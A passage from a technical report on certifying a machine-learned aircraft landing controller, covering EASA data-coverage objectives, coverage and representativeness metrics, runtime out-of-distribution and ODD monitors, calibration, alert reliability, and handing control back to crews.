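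Next, they removed cells in which no collision could develop. With 10 seconds left, an aircraft with a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of only 533 feet. A vertical separation of 100 feet counts as a near collision, so they could ignore any intruder more than 633 feet above or below. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells. Coverage fell to 2.62% because more than two thirds of the cells with data were among those removed.

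The full set of VCAS inputs gives about 55 million cells. Stefani and colleagues reduced this to the starting figure of 192,000 by treating the previous advice and the intruder's vertical speed as having a single value each. The intruder flew level in all the simulations. The developers could therefore fill every remaining cell without simulating a climbing or descending intruder, and a pilot who heard that coverage was 100% would have no way of knowing that.

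The 1.97 million rows also provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples, which EASA's definition of representativeness calls for. The rows record successive moments of simulated encounters, so neighbouring rows are nearly identical. For the same reason, the developers of the landing controller should count landings rather than time steps.

### Checking the proportions

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues later checked representativeness by comparing simulation data with a target distribution for each parameter (*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2026). They recommend taking the target from real operations if possible, and otherwise from representative simulations, physical reasoning or expert knowledge, in that order. In their demonstration, they used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

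EASA lists the chi-squared test among the suitable methods. It calculates how likely the observed differences from the target would be if they were due to chance. With a very large data set, the test detects differences that are too small to matter. Stefani and colleagues tried it on the time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as intended, and the test rejected the data at every number of bands. They replaced it with measures of how large the difference is, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

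D = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the share of the target distribution in band i and Qᵢ is the share of the data there. D is zero when the two match, and it increases most where the target expects many examples and the data contain few. Stefani and colleagues rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but these thresholds are their own suggestions and not regulatory limits.

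| Parameter | Bands containing data | D | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude (VCAS) | 89.65% | 1.04 | Fail |
| Own vertical speed (VCAS) | 64.35% | 1.55 | Fail |
| Time to closest approach (VCAS) | 100% | 0.0002 | Excellent |
| Distance to intruder (HCAS) | 100% | 0.02 | Excellent |
| Bearing of intruder (HCAS) | 99.41% | 1.12 | Fail |
| Relative heading (HCAS) | 95.29% | 1.16 | Fail |

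The bearing data fail the coverage test even though they reach almost every band. Most of the relative altitude data lie within 500 feet of zero, as expected from simulations of near collisions, while the target distribution is spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The mismatch could come from the assumed target as much as from the data, and the divergence cannot distinguish between the two.

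They also calculated a second measure, Cramér's V, which came to 0.17 for relative altitude, a value rated "good". This result looks like a mistake. The paper gives the formula as V = √(χ²/n), where χ² is the chi-squared statistic and n is the number of samples. By that formula, such a low value would mean that the data nearly match the target, but the paper's plot of the altitudes shows that they don't. The calculation probably also divided by the number of bands. Without that step, relative altitude would fail on both measures.

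### Plots, trees and comparisons between data sets

For data with many dimensions, EASA describes several other methods, most of them from MLEAP. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most and projects every example onto the first two or three, so that a person can see the whole set in one plot. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and regards clusters and empty spaces as possible signs of incompleteness. An expert has to interpret them, because an empty corner in a plot of the landing data might be a real condition missing from the data, such as a strong crosswind in haze, or a combination that never occurs. The projection also discards the other directions, so landings with a high sun and a low sun can fall on the same spot, and the plot wouldn't reveal that one of them was missing. Nor does an evenly filled plot show that the data are representative,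 since real arrivals would cluster in light winds.

Graph-based analysis divides the examples by one feature after another, forming a tree that shows how many examples have each combination of features. Suppose the landing controller has 10,000 training landings (all figures in this example are illustrative). The tree might show that 1,100 of them had a crosswind of 15 to 20 knots, that 330 of those also had visibility of 2 to 5 kilometres, and that only 40 of those had a gust spread of 10 to 15 knots. Each split looks reasonable on its own, but the training data contain very few examples of all three conditions together. EASA suggests this method for data with few dimensions, where developers have already chosen meaningful features; a tree built on individual pixels would be useless.

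Sample-wise similarity compares one data set with another, such as the test set with the training set. One simple version finds the most similar training landing for each test landing. If many test landings have no close match, the two sets cover different conditions. The developers have to decide what "similar" means, for example whether a 5-knot difference in crosswind counts as much as a one-kilometre difference in visibility. The method also misses any gap that the two sets share, so they can match perfectly even if neither contains a landing on a runway with worn paint.

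EASA also mentions entropy, a measure of how varied the examples' contents are. Developers can use it to find complicated regions that probably need more examples, such as airports with cluttered surroundings, but the result depends on which elements of the data they analyse.

In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe testing such methods on small data sets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. They rejected few of the methods. The tests gave useful information about tables and images, but not about speech converted into numerical representations. Before testing, the project had identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and no method could isolate even a few of them.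 Galibert and colleagues call the information from all the methods "fuzzy", recommend using several together, and conclude that experts must analyse the results rigorously.

Expert judgement is hard to avoid, but it leaves room for wishful thinking. A developer who has already run 10,000 simulations may look at a gap in a plot and decide that it doesn't matter. EASA advises applicants to set the requirements for choosing and verifying a method before using it, so that they don't justify the result afterwards.

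Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point, can enclose regions outside the true ODD. They instead centre a smooth bump on each data point and include a condition in the ODD if the combined height of the bumps there is above a threshold. Repeated visits to nearly the same condition don't change the shape, but the method keeps the number of visits as evidence of coverage. Keeping this number is sensible because the boundary can contain both a condition reached in one landing and a condition reached in 500.

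### Two coverage figures for the landing controller

Suppose the developers count a cell as covered if it holds at least 10 of the 10,000 training landings. Of the 504 permitted cells, 420 meet this threshold, so coverage by cell is 83%. Of the 84 that fall short, 72 are empty and make up the crosswind band above 20 knots. The other 12 are the cells at the end of the tree, with a crosswind of 15 to 20 knots, strong gusts and visibility of 2 to 5 kilometres, and they contain 40 landings in total.

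The developers expect only 2% of operations to take place in the thin cells. If wᵢ is the share of expected operations in cell i, and nᵢ the number of training landings there, then

coverage by exposure = Σ wᵢ, over the cells where nᵢ ≥ 10

which gives 98%. Each figure is correct, and either could mislead a pilot.

About one approach in fifty is in conditions that the controller has hardly practised, but a pilot who hears "83%" may conclude that it is one in six and take over far too often. The 98% figure is an average over all weather, whereas a crew already knows something about the weather on its own approach. A pilot who hears only that average may conclude that gaps in training are too rare to think about. All the thin cells have crosswinds above 15 knots, so if 4% of approaches are that windy, half of those are in thin cells and coverage by exposure on a windy day is 50%.

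Rare conditions can also produce most of the failures. If one landing in ten fails in the thin cells and one in a thousand fails elsewhere, 100,000 landings will include about 200 failures in the thin cells and 98 in the rest. The 98% also depends on a forecast of operations and would fall if the airline added a windy coastal airport.

The approach from the opening example, with an 18-knot crosswind and visibility of 3 kilometres, counts as covered in both figures if the gusts are light. Its cell holds only about a dozen landings, just above the minimum of 10. If the developers raised the minimum to 20, every cell above 15 knots would fail, and coverage by cell would drop to 324 out of 504, or 64%, assuming all the cells below 15 knots still passed.

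The choice of parameters can change the result even more. If the developers add image contrast, blur, runway wetness and wear of the painted markings, each with four bands, the number of cells rises to 504 × 4⁴ = 129,024. 10,000 landings could then reach less than 8% of the cells, even if each landing were in a different one, and could put 10 landings in less than 1% of them. The training data are the same, but the developers have described them in more detail. A supplier that leaves out awkward parameters will therefore report better coverage than a more careful competitor.

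Checking parameters two at a time can keep the count manageable, and Stefani and colleagues say EASA anticipates this approach in another objective, LM-16. Nine parameters make 36 pairs, which in the landing example give 511 permitted combinations of two bands. Each landing fills 36 of those combinations, so 10,000 landings could plausibly fill them all. But a data set can pass this check without a single landing that has gusts, haze and a low sun together, as long as each pair of these conditions appears in some landing.

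Some conditions have no natural bands. EASA's example is the backgrounds in images, which nobody could list completely. A measure from road-vehicle research can at least show that a list is incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on AI-based trajectory planners, describes two types of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues introduced. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded driving scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the recorded driving fits the developers' catalogue of scenarios. Low coverage of the second type means that vehicles are meeting situations the catalogue omits. For a route planner's training data, the paper proposes a measure similar to the first type, the number of road contexts in the data.

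### Controllers that learn by practice

In reinforcement learning, a controller's own actions shape its training conditions, so coverage must include the states the aircraft actually passed through, such as its drift and bank angle at 50 feet. The 504 cells leave out these states because they describe only the weather, the light and the aircraft's mass.

The VCAS simulations show how a system's behaviour can restrict its own data, even though VCAS did not learn by trial and error. About 30 seconds before the closest approach, the simulated aircraft began to follow the network's advice and settled at one of a few vertical speeds, such as those for a climb or a strong climb. Stefani and colleagues found data in only 64% of the vertical-speed bands.

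The range of states a controller practises in can also narrow as the controller improves. Early in training, the landing controller often drifts far from the centreline. Later it rarely does, so it gets little practice at recovering. If a gust then pushes the aircraft 10 metres sideways, the controller may be in a state it last encountered when it was still landing badly. Developers can check for this by recording the states visited late in training separately, because a total for the whole of training would hide the problem. They can correct it by starting some practice landings away from the centreline.

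The usefulness of every count also depends on how closely the simulator matches real conditions. If the simulated wind is steady but the real wind swirls around a hangar beside the runway, 200 practice landings at 15 to 20 knots may do very little to prepare the controller for that airport. Under DM-07, the test data for safety-related applications should ideally come from real operations, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. The developers won't fly real landings in all 504 cells, but they can fly some in a few cells and check whether the recordings resemble the simulated landings there. If they don't, the developers should not count the simulated landings in those cells as coverage until they correct the simulator.

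### From coverage to competence

A learned model can do well between its training examples, so it may perform well even in a cell that contains no training data. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the shape of flexible robots that bend when tendons pull on them. The networks were accurate for robot designs that were not in the training data. However, they only predicted shapes and did not control anything. The data also came from a simulator that Frieden and colleagues treated as the truth, so the result doesn't show how well the networks would predict the shape of a real robot with friction. The attitude controller that developers trained without wind also flew well in wind.

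A controller is more likely to handle a gap in its training data if the correct response changes smoothly across that gap. A landing controller that has practised in winds of 12 and 16 knots will probably manage 14. It is less likely to manage a wind in which the rudder reaches its limit for the first time, or a sun angle that suddenly puts glare into the camera. A cell count does not show where such abrupt changes occur, but an engineer who knows the aircraft can often predict them.

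Poor performance in densely covered conditions is harder to anticipate. One example is the landing controller's weak spot in haze, at 6 knots and 5 kilometres. Stefani and colleagues explain more generally that this can happen because coverage describes the inputs, while a network works with an internal representation of them, which can place inputs with different meanings close together and similar inputs far apart.

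More data of the same kind may not help. The MLEAP contractors tried to offset the effect of unbalanced data on a model for ACAS Xu and found no clear improvement in how well it generalised. In reinforcement learning, the reward may also be at fault. If the developers penalise hard touchdowns but hardly penalise drift, further practice in crosswinds will teach the controller to land softly, but it will still drift off target.

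Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. They compare it with software testing, where a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Putting one scenario in a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

"Necessary" applies more to test data than to training data. A controller may perform well in a cell where it never trained, but developers can't claim that it does until they test it there. Testing also takes far more than one landing per cell. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a safe landing is at least 95%, developers need 59 safe landings in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That is 29,736 test landings for 504 cells and about 7.6 million for 129,024 cells. Developers will have to group cells and assume that performance is similar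 within each group, although the weak spot in haze shows how that assumption can fail.

### What developers can truthfully say about coverage

Developers can tell operators which conditions the controller trained on, in terms they recognise. For the landing controller, they could write: "This controller trained on 10,000 simulated landings. None had a crosswind above 20 knots. Only 40 combined a crosswind of 15 to 20 knots with strong gusts and visibility of 2 to 5 kilometres." If the developers also defined "strong gusts", a crew could compare this description with the weather report before starting the approach, which it could not do with "83%" or "98%".

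To claim that the controller will land safely in the conditions it practised, or that it will fail in the others, the developers need test results for those conditions. For an 18-knot crosswind with light gusts and visibility of 3 kilometres, the coverage statement contains no warning, and only the tests show that the controller falls short.

If the developers publish a percentage, they also need to state the parameters, the width of the bands, the minimum number of landings per cell, whether the landings were real or simulated, and any forecast of operations they used. All of that belongs in the engineering file, because few crews would have time to use it. The developers have to repeat the count whenever they retrain the controller on different data, since even a short sentence such as "none had a crosswind above 20 knots" may no longer be true.

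## Detecting in operation that the controller is outside its envelope

A crew can compare the weather report with the printed limits before an approach, but the wind may change on the way down, and the crew cannot measure the blur in a camera image. Developers can add monitors, which run alongside the controller and raise an alert when conditions, inputs or outputs look abnormal. An ODD monitor compares measured conditions, such as crosswind, with declared limits. An out-of-distribution detector calculates how far the current input lies from the training data. Output confidence is an estimate of how likely the output is to be right or adequate.

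These signals correspond to the declared envelope, training coverage and the performance region, so they can disagree wherever those boundaries do.

### What EASA expects

Under Objective DA-02 of Issue 02, applicants include monitoring in the requirements for the learned part from the start. EASA lists monitoring of the operational design domain (ODD) separately from detection of out-of-distribution inputs. Five later objectives describe what the finished system should be able to do. The examples here are invented.

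| Objective | What the system should do | Example for the landing controller |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in its output | Estimated chance of a safe landing: 97% |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are within the ODD, in range and distribution | Crosswind of 26 knots against an ODD limit of 25 |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within performance boundaries | Rudder command swings from full left to full right in a fifth of a second |
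| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence is at the specified level | Estimate falls below the required 95% |
| EXP-08 | Make the results of this monitoring available for recording | Every alert, with its time and cause |

EXP-05 covers both range and distribution because a range check on individual landings can miss a change in the overall pattern. Suppose the developers expected 4% of approaches to have crosswinds above 15 knots, and the airline then adds a windy coastal airport. Of the next 500 landings, 45 have such winds, when 20 were expected. All 45 are within the limits, so a range check raises no alert. But at the expected rate, the standard deviation of that count is √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4, so the 25 extra landings are very unlikely to be due to chance. The developers' average success rate therefore no longer describes this airline's operations.

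A crew can't do anything about such a shift during an approach, but the engineers can, and this is one reason to record the data. EASA gives this kind of drift as an example of what applicants can look for in recordings from daily operations.

### Rule checks on measured conditions

The simplest ODD monitor compares each operating value with its limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at DLR for a simulated air taxi. An onboard network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad. The OD allows heights up to 100 metres, speeds up to 15 metres per second and camera tilts up to 45 degrees. The network's ODD is narrower, with heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and tilts up to 10 degrees.

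Even a simple comparison requires measuring the right quantity. The satellite receiver gave height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor subtracted the terrain height from a stored map to find height above ground. It also checked the aircraft's position against virtual fences, with a separate "close to violation" status before the aircraft crossed one.

In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times, with mannequins on the ground for every flight but the first, and recorded 6,993 images. On half the flights the team deliberately broke an ODD limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. In these images, 74% of the network's detections were real and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images taken within the ODD, the figures were 96% and 87%.

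The limits separated good conditions from bad ones. But the improvement from the filter depends on the mix of flights, so an operator who normally stays within the limits would gain much less. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, where this kind of monitor raises no alert.

The landing controller's ODD extends to 25 knots of crosswind, but the crew's limit is 20. A monitor that checks only the ODD, as EXP-05 requires, would not issue an alert at 22 knots, so the crew also needs alerts based on the OD.

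The developers can also base rules on test results. In visibility of 3 kilometres, the tests support only 10 knots of crosswind. A rule that lowers the limit to 10 knots whenever visibility is below 6 kilometres would flag the 18-knot approach in haze from the opening example, without any machine learning. It would also raise some unnecessary alerts between 3 and 6 kilometres, where the true limit may be higher.

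A rule check misses any condition that it doesn't measure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken on approach. The operational design domain (ODD) required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper on railways, points out that writing down an ODD helps engineers decide which sensors they need to detect its limits. Adding a sensor is much easier at that stage than after certification.

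### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution detector for images usually starts by reducing each image to a few numbers. Torens and colleagues used brightness, saturation (strength of colour), entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the amount of edges. They calculated these for every training image, fitted a curve to the distribution of each, and chose a cut-off beyond which there were too few training images to trust the network. In flight, the detector calculates the same four numbers and flags an image if any is beyond its cut-off. If each cut-off excludes 1% of the training images, the detector will flag up to 4% of images like those in the training set.

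On the last DLR flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate blur. The edge score never exceeded 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison flights, so any cut-off between those values would have separated the two groups. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a detector without the edge score would probably have missed the fault. However, this was a single, severe, artificial fault, and a thin film of dirt might reduce the edge score much less.

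Checking properties one at a time also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance takes the relationships between properties into account:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the list of values for the current input, μ holds their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. With two properties, measured in standard deviations from their averages as z₁ and z₂ and with a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

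d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose contrast and edges have a correlation of 0.8 in the landing controller's training images, since hazy pictures are low in both. An image two standard deviations below average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the training mean. An image two standard deviations above average on contrast and two below on edges has a distance of 6.3. A cut-off of 3 accepts the first image and flags the second, which might come from a smeared lens on a clear day. Separate cut-offs at 2.5 standard deviations for contrast and edges would accept both images.

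Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) applied this distance to learned controllers in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*. They trained robot arms from human demonstrations on tasks such as scooping rice from one bowl into another. For the rice task, they used the part of the policy that encodes its inputs to convert the camera images and the robot's pose into a list of 1,056 numbers. They calculated the average and covariance of these lists over the training data, then used both to calculate how far each observation from the trials was from that average.

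In the trial they examined most closely, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations moved the spoon outside the target bowl after about 25 seconds and got stuck. Its distance peaked there at about 160. Two policies trained on 60 demonstrations started at around 40 and stayed much lower than the weaker policy. (A distance of 40 is less extreme than it sounds. With 1,056 bell-shaped variables, a typical training example would itself be about √1056, or 32, from the average, so developers cannot reuse a cut-off from a detector with four properties.)

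The distance was less useful for comparing good policies. The two policies trained on 60 demonstrations moved an average of 41.0 and 49.2 grams of rice, yet their distances were similar. Both also had peaks near the end of the trial, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance is better at identifying failures and stuck states than at predicting final performance. A person decided when to take over in these experiments, so the results don't show how much warning an automatic alert would have given. The largest peak came after the spoon had missed the bowl, and a warning that came after the error would be too late in a landing.

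An average can also be a poor summary of the training data. If the landing controller trained at midday and at night but never at dusk, the average brightness may be close to that of dusk, and dusk images would have a small Mahalanobis distance despite being unlike any in training. A density score avoids this problem by counting or weighting nearby training examples. Christensen and colleagues' method, for example, adds up smooth bumps around data points. Density scores need more data and computation as the number of properties grows.

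No distance or density score can detect errors on familiar inputs, such as those in the landing controller's weak spot in haze.

### Output confidence and calibration

Many networks already produce a score that looks like a probability, but Dario and colleagues note that networks are often too confident when they are wrong. A common alternative is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to agree where the training data constrained them and diverge elsewhere.

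Disagreement between networks' commands can be a misleading sign that a controller is outside its envelope, because one network might straighten the aircraft early and another late, and both might land safely. Suppose the developers instead train five networks to predict, from the aircraft's current state and camera image, the probability that the landing will meet every touchdown limit. In clear air, the predictions range from 0.95 to 0.98. In haze with an 18-knot crosswind, they are 0.96, 0.71, 0.88, 0.55 and 0.93, so the average falls to 0.81 and the spread grows to 0.41. The developers could set an alert for an average below 0.95 or a spread above 0.10, and this case would meet both conditions.

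The average and the spread of the networks' predictions measure different things. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, distinguish uncertainty in the data, such as the roll of a die, from uncertainty in the model due to a lack of training data. A violent gust in the last second makes any landing less certain, however much the controller has trained. If all five networks predict 0.80, the landing is probably risky for a reason they have learned well. If their predictions range from 0.55 to 0.96, more training in those conditions might help.

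A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outcomes match the stated probabilities. Of all the landings to which the system gives a 90% chance of success, about 90% should succeed. (EASA's note on calibration, in a passage on models that stand in for slower simulations, says only that a calibrated model "produces calibrated probabilities".) Developers can measure the mismatch by sorting test landings into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

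ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of landings in group b, N is the total, a_b is the share that succeeded and c_b is the average confidence. Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 test landings the confidence averages 98% and 97% succeed, while in the other 200 it averages 90% and only 75% succeed. The error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. That sounds small, but the estimate is 15 points too high in the group where the crew most needs it. Sicking and colleagues mention another measure, the expected tail loss, for examining the worst cases.

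Low calibration error doesn't make the estimate informative either. Of those 1,000 landings, 926 succeeded. A system that displayed "92.6%" on every approach would have zero calibration error but wouldn't help anyone recognise a dangerous approach.

Ensembles can also miss a weakness, because all five networks usually learn from the same data and can share a mistake. If the simulated outcomes didn't reflect the weak spot in haze, all five could predict a safe landing there with hardly any spread. An ensemble also multiplies the computation, which matters on an aircraft with limited hardware.

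### What happens when monitors are combined

For the landing controller, the three signals would respond differently to the conditions in the first section's table. In this comparison, the ODD monitor checks only the printed limits of 20 knots and 2 kilometres.

| Condition | ODD monitor | Out-of-distribution detector | Output confidence | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 knots, 3 km | No alert | Depends on the cut-off | Low, if calibrated there | Below requirement |
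| 6 knots, 5 km | No alert | No alert | May be wrongly high | Below requirement |
| 18 knots, 9 km | No alert | Depends on the cut-off | High, if calibrated there | Meets requirement |
| 22 knots, 9 km | Alert | Alert | May be high | Meets requirement |
| 8 knots, 1.7 km | Alert | No alert | Unverified | None |

Training data are sparse for both 18-knot approaches, so a detector with a strict cut-off flags both and one with a loose cut-off flags neither, although only the hazy approach is a problem.

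Dario and colleagues measured the effect of combining monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. They applied a rule check on position and attitude first, then a detector using the four image properties from the DLR work, and last a monitor of the runway-finding network's internal values. To build the last monitor, they recorded the values just before the output for correct detections, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. It rejects values outside all the boxes. They classify such methods with confidence scores and ensembles because all depend on how the network has processed the input.

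| Monitors | Share of all images: errors caught | Share of all images: correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, so the three monitors together caught 48% of the errors. They rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%.

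These figures depend partly on definitions. An image from outside the permitted approach path counts as a false rejection if the network found the runway, even though the rule check is meant to reject such images. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework and applied a strict standard for a correct detection. Even so, they conclude that the monitored system's availability is too low for safety-critical use. The monitor of internal values did best on these ordinary images, probably because it was the only one built from examples of the network being right.

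### How often an alert is right

Alerts about rare events are often false even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 landings take place outside the landing controller's envelope. A monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It therefore raises 47.5 correct alerts on average and 99.5 false ones, or 147 in total, of which 32% are right. In general,

share of alerts that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

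where π is the share of landings outside the envelope (the base rate), c is the share of these that the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate on the others.

Moving the threshold changes c and f together. To see by how much, suppose that the monitor's score follows a bell curve for landings inside the envelope and another of the same width for landings outside it, with their centres about four standard deviations apart. This reproduces the 95% and 1% at one threshold and gives the rates at others. (All these figures are illustrative.)

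| Threshold | Caught | False-alarm rate | Missed landings | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 60% | 0.01% | 20 | 1 | 97% |
| Strict | 81% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 80% |
| Original | 95% | 1% | 2.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 0.5 | 497.5 | 9% |

The loose threshold catches two more landings than the original but raises about 400 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary go-around, and on whether crews start to ignore the alerts. Improving both columns requires a better monitor, whose two curves overlap less.

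How often landings fall outside the limits matters as much as the monitor's threshold. If crews respect the limits and only 5 landings in 10,000 are outside, fewer than 5% of the original monitor's alerts will be right. If the monitor runs only on the windiest 500 approaches, and all 50 outside landings are among them, 91% will be right. In a test campaign like DLR's, with half the flights outside the limits, the figure would be 99%. Developers therefore can't promise crews the alert reliability they measured in a test campaign. They can report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and recalculate the share of alerts that will be right for the expected operation.

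A "1% false-alarm rate" also needs a stated unit, such as per image or per landing. A camera monitor that checks 15 images a second makes 900 checks in the last minute of an approach. If it wrongly flags one image in 1,000, and errors in successive images are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per landing is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or 59%. The real figure would be lower because successive images are similar, but a per-image rate is still a poor guide to how many alerts a crew will receive.

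### Delay and flicker

Developers can reduce false alarms by averaging measurements or by waiting for several abnormal readings in a row, but both methods delay the alert. Suppose the crosswind jumps from 14 to 24 knots when the aircraft is at 200 feet, and the monitor uses a 10-second running average. The average reaches the 20-knot alert threshold after 6 seconds. If the monitor then waits 2 seconds to confirm the reading, the alert comes 8 seconds after the wind changed. At 700 feet a minute, the aircraft has descended 93 feet by then, and the crew has about 9 seconds left before touchdown instead of 17.

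An earlier warning threshold can recover some of that time. Torens and colleagues suggest warning boundaries that allow for the time a person or a backup function needs to respond. If the crosswind can rise by half a knot per second and the crew needs 8 seconds, the warning has to come at 16 knots, 4 knots below the limit. On many approaches the crosswind will reach 16 knots but never 20, so the crew will receive more unnecessary warnings. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents another option, which is to train monitors to predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD. Such a monitor may gain time when conditions worsen steadily, but it will have little evidence from which to predict a sudden gust.

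Near a boundary, an alert can also flicker. If the measured crosswind has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 knots, a true crosswind of 19 knots will be measured as above 20 knots about 31% of the time. If successive readings were 19, 21, 19.5, 20.5, 18.5, 20.2, 18 and 16.5 knots, an alert with a single threshold at 20 knots would switch on and off three times.

Hysteresis reduces this by using separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state. If the alert switches on above 20 knots and off only below 17, the same readings switch it on once, at 21, and off once, at 16.5. The gap should be wider than the usual variation in the measurement. However, the alert stays on for some time after the wind has returned to an acceptable 18 knots. Hysteresis also doesn't stop the first false reading above 20 from triggering the alert, so developers may combine it with a short confirmation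 time.

Confirmation times can be part of a monitor's rules. He and Schumann, at NASA's Ames Research Center, combined a network that steers an unmanned aircraft along the runway centreline with a run-time monitor. According to Torens and colleagues, the monitor uses temporal logic, a notation for rules about how conditions change over time, and can switch to another network or a conventional controller. Flicker is more serious in such a system because every change of state could change who or what is steering. Torens and colleagues ask whether a learned function should be allowed to restart at all after a monitor has switched it off. Switching it off permanently eliminates flicker, but the function will seldom be available if inputs often leave the ODD briefly.

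### The monitor's own operating envelope

A monitor depends on sensors, thresholds and often training data, so it too works only in certain conditions. Dario and colleagues demonstrated this by adding fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to their test images at three levels of severity. With the heaviest noise, the runway-finding network made errors on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor of its internal values missed 94% of those errors because the noise disrupted those values. The detector based on image properties rejected all of the images with the heaviest noise.

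That detector failed in other conditions. With moderate frosted blur, the network made errors on 38.6% of the images, and the detector missed about 85% of those errors. With the heaviest fog, the network succeeded on 71% of the images, but the detector rejected 95% of all the images. A crew using it in such fog would see an alert almost constantly, usually when the network was right.

The landing monitor's 95% catch rate is also an average over particular tests. The rate will be higher for a 30-knot crosswind than for a 21-knot one, and may be much lower at an airport where the wind sensor is far from the runway. If the ensemble was calibrated on simulated landings, nobody knows whether that calibration holds in real haze. Developers should therefore record the conditions in which they tested the monitor, as they do for the controller, and test it most thoroughly near the boundary. *Assurance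 Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes work towards this at DLR, where a simulator generates scenarios within and on the edges of an ODD, with varying daylight, rain, snow and fog, while a monitor supervises the ODD's limits.

Separate sensors help because they are less likely to fail together. A smeared lens can mislead both the controller and a detector that uses the same camera, but it won't affect a wind sensor. Rule checks are also a useful backstop for learned monitors, since engineers can verify the rules by conventional methods, as Dario and colleagues note.

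A monitor also needs an output for when it lacks the data to check whether the controller is inside its envelope. Without one, a crew that sees no alert cannot tell whether the check succeeded or failed, for example because the wind report is 40 minutes old or the position signal has dropped out. Developers can give the monitor three outputs (inside, outside and unknown) and set a maximum age for each measurement, after which the output changes to "unknown".

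## Deciding who acts at the boundary and what operators must be told

Developers must decide in advance what happens when a monitor indicates that the landing controller has left its envelope. The system can keep the controller from engaging, switch to a simpler controller, return control to the crew, or continue with a warning.

| Response | What the operator must know | Time needed | How it fails |
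|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to engage | That the system is unavailable, why, and what to do instead | Enough to plan an alternative | Conditions worsen after engagement |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Which controller is active and what its limits are | Almost none for the switch, several seconds for the operator to notice it | The same conditions defeat both controllers, or the operator misses the switch |
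| Hand control back | What the vehicle is doing, what is wrong and how long is left | Enough to notice, understand and take over | The operator isn't ready, or the task is also too hard by hand |
| Continue with a warning | What may go wrong, what it looks like and when to step in | Enough to recognise trouble and still correct it | The operator discounts the warning or steps in too late |

Refusing to engage is the easiest response to get right, because nobody is relying on the controller yet. At 1,000 feet, descending at 700 feet a minute, the crew has about 86 seconds before touchdown. The message should give the reason for the refusal, such as "crosswind 22, limit 20", so that the crew can ask for another runway. If it says only "unavailable", they may keep pressing the button.

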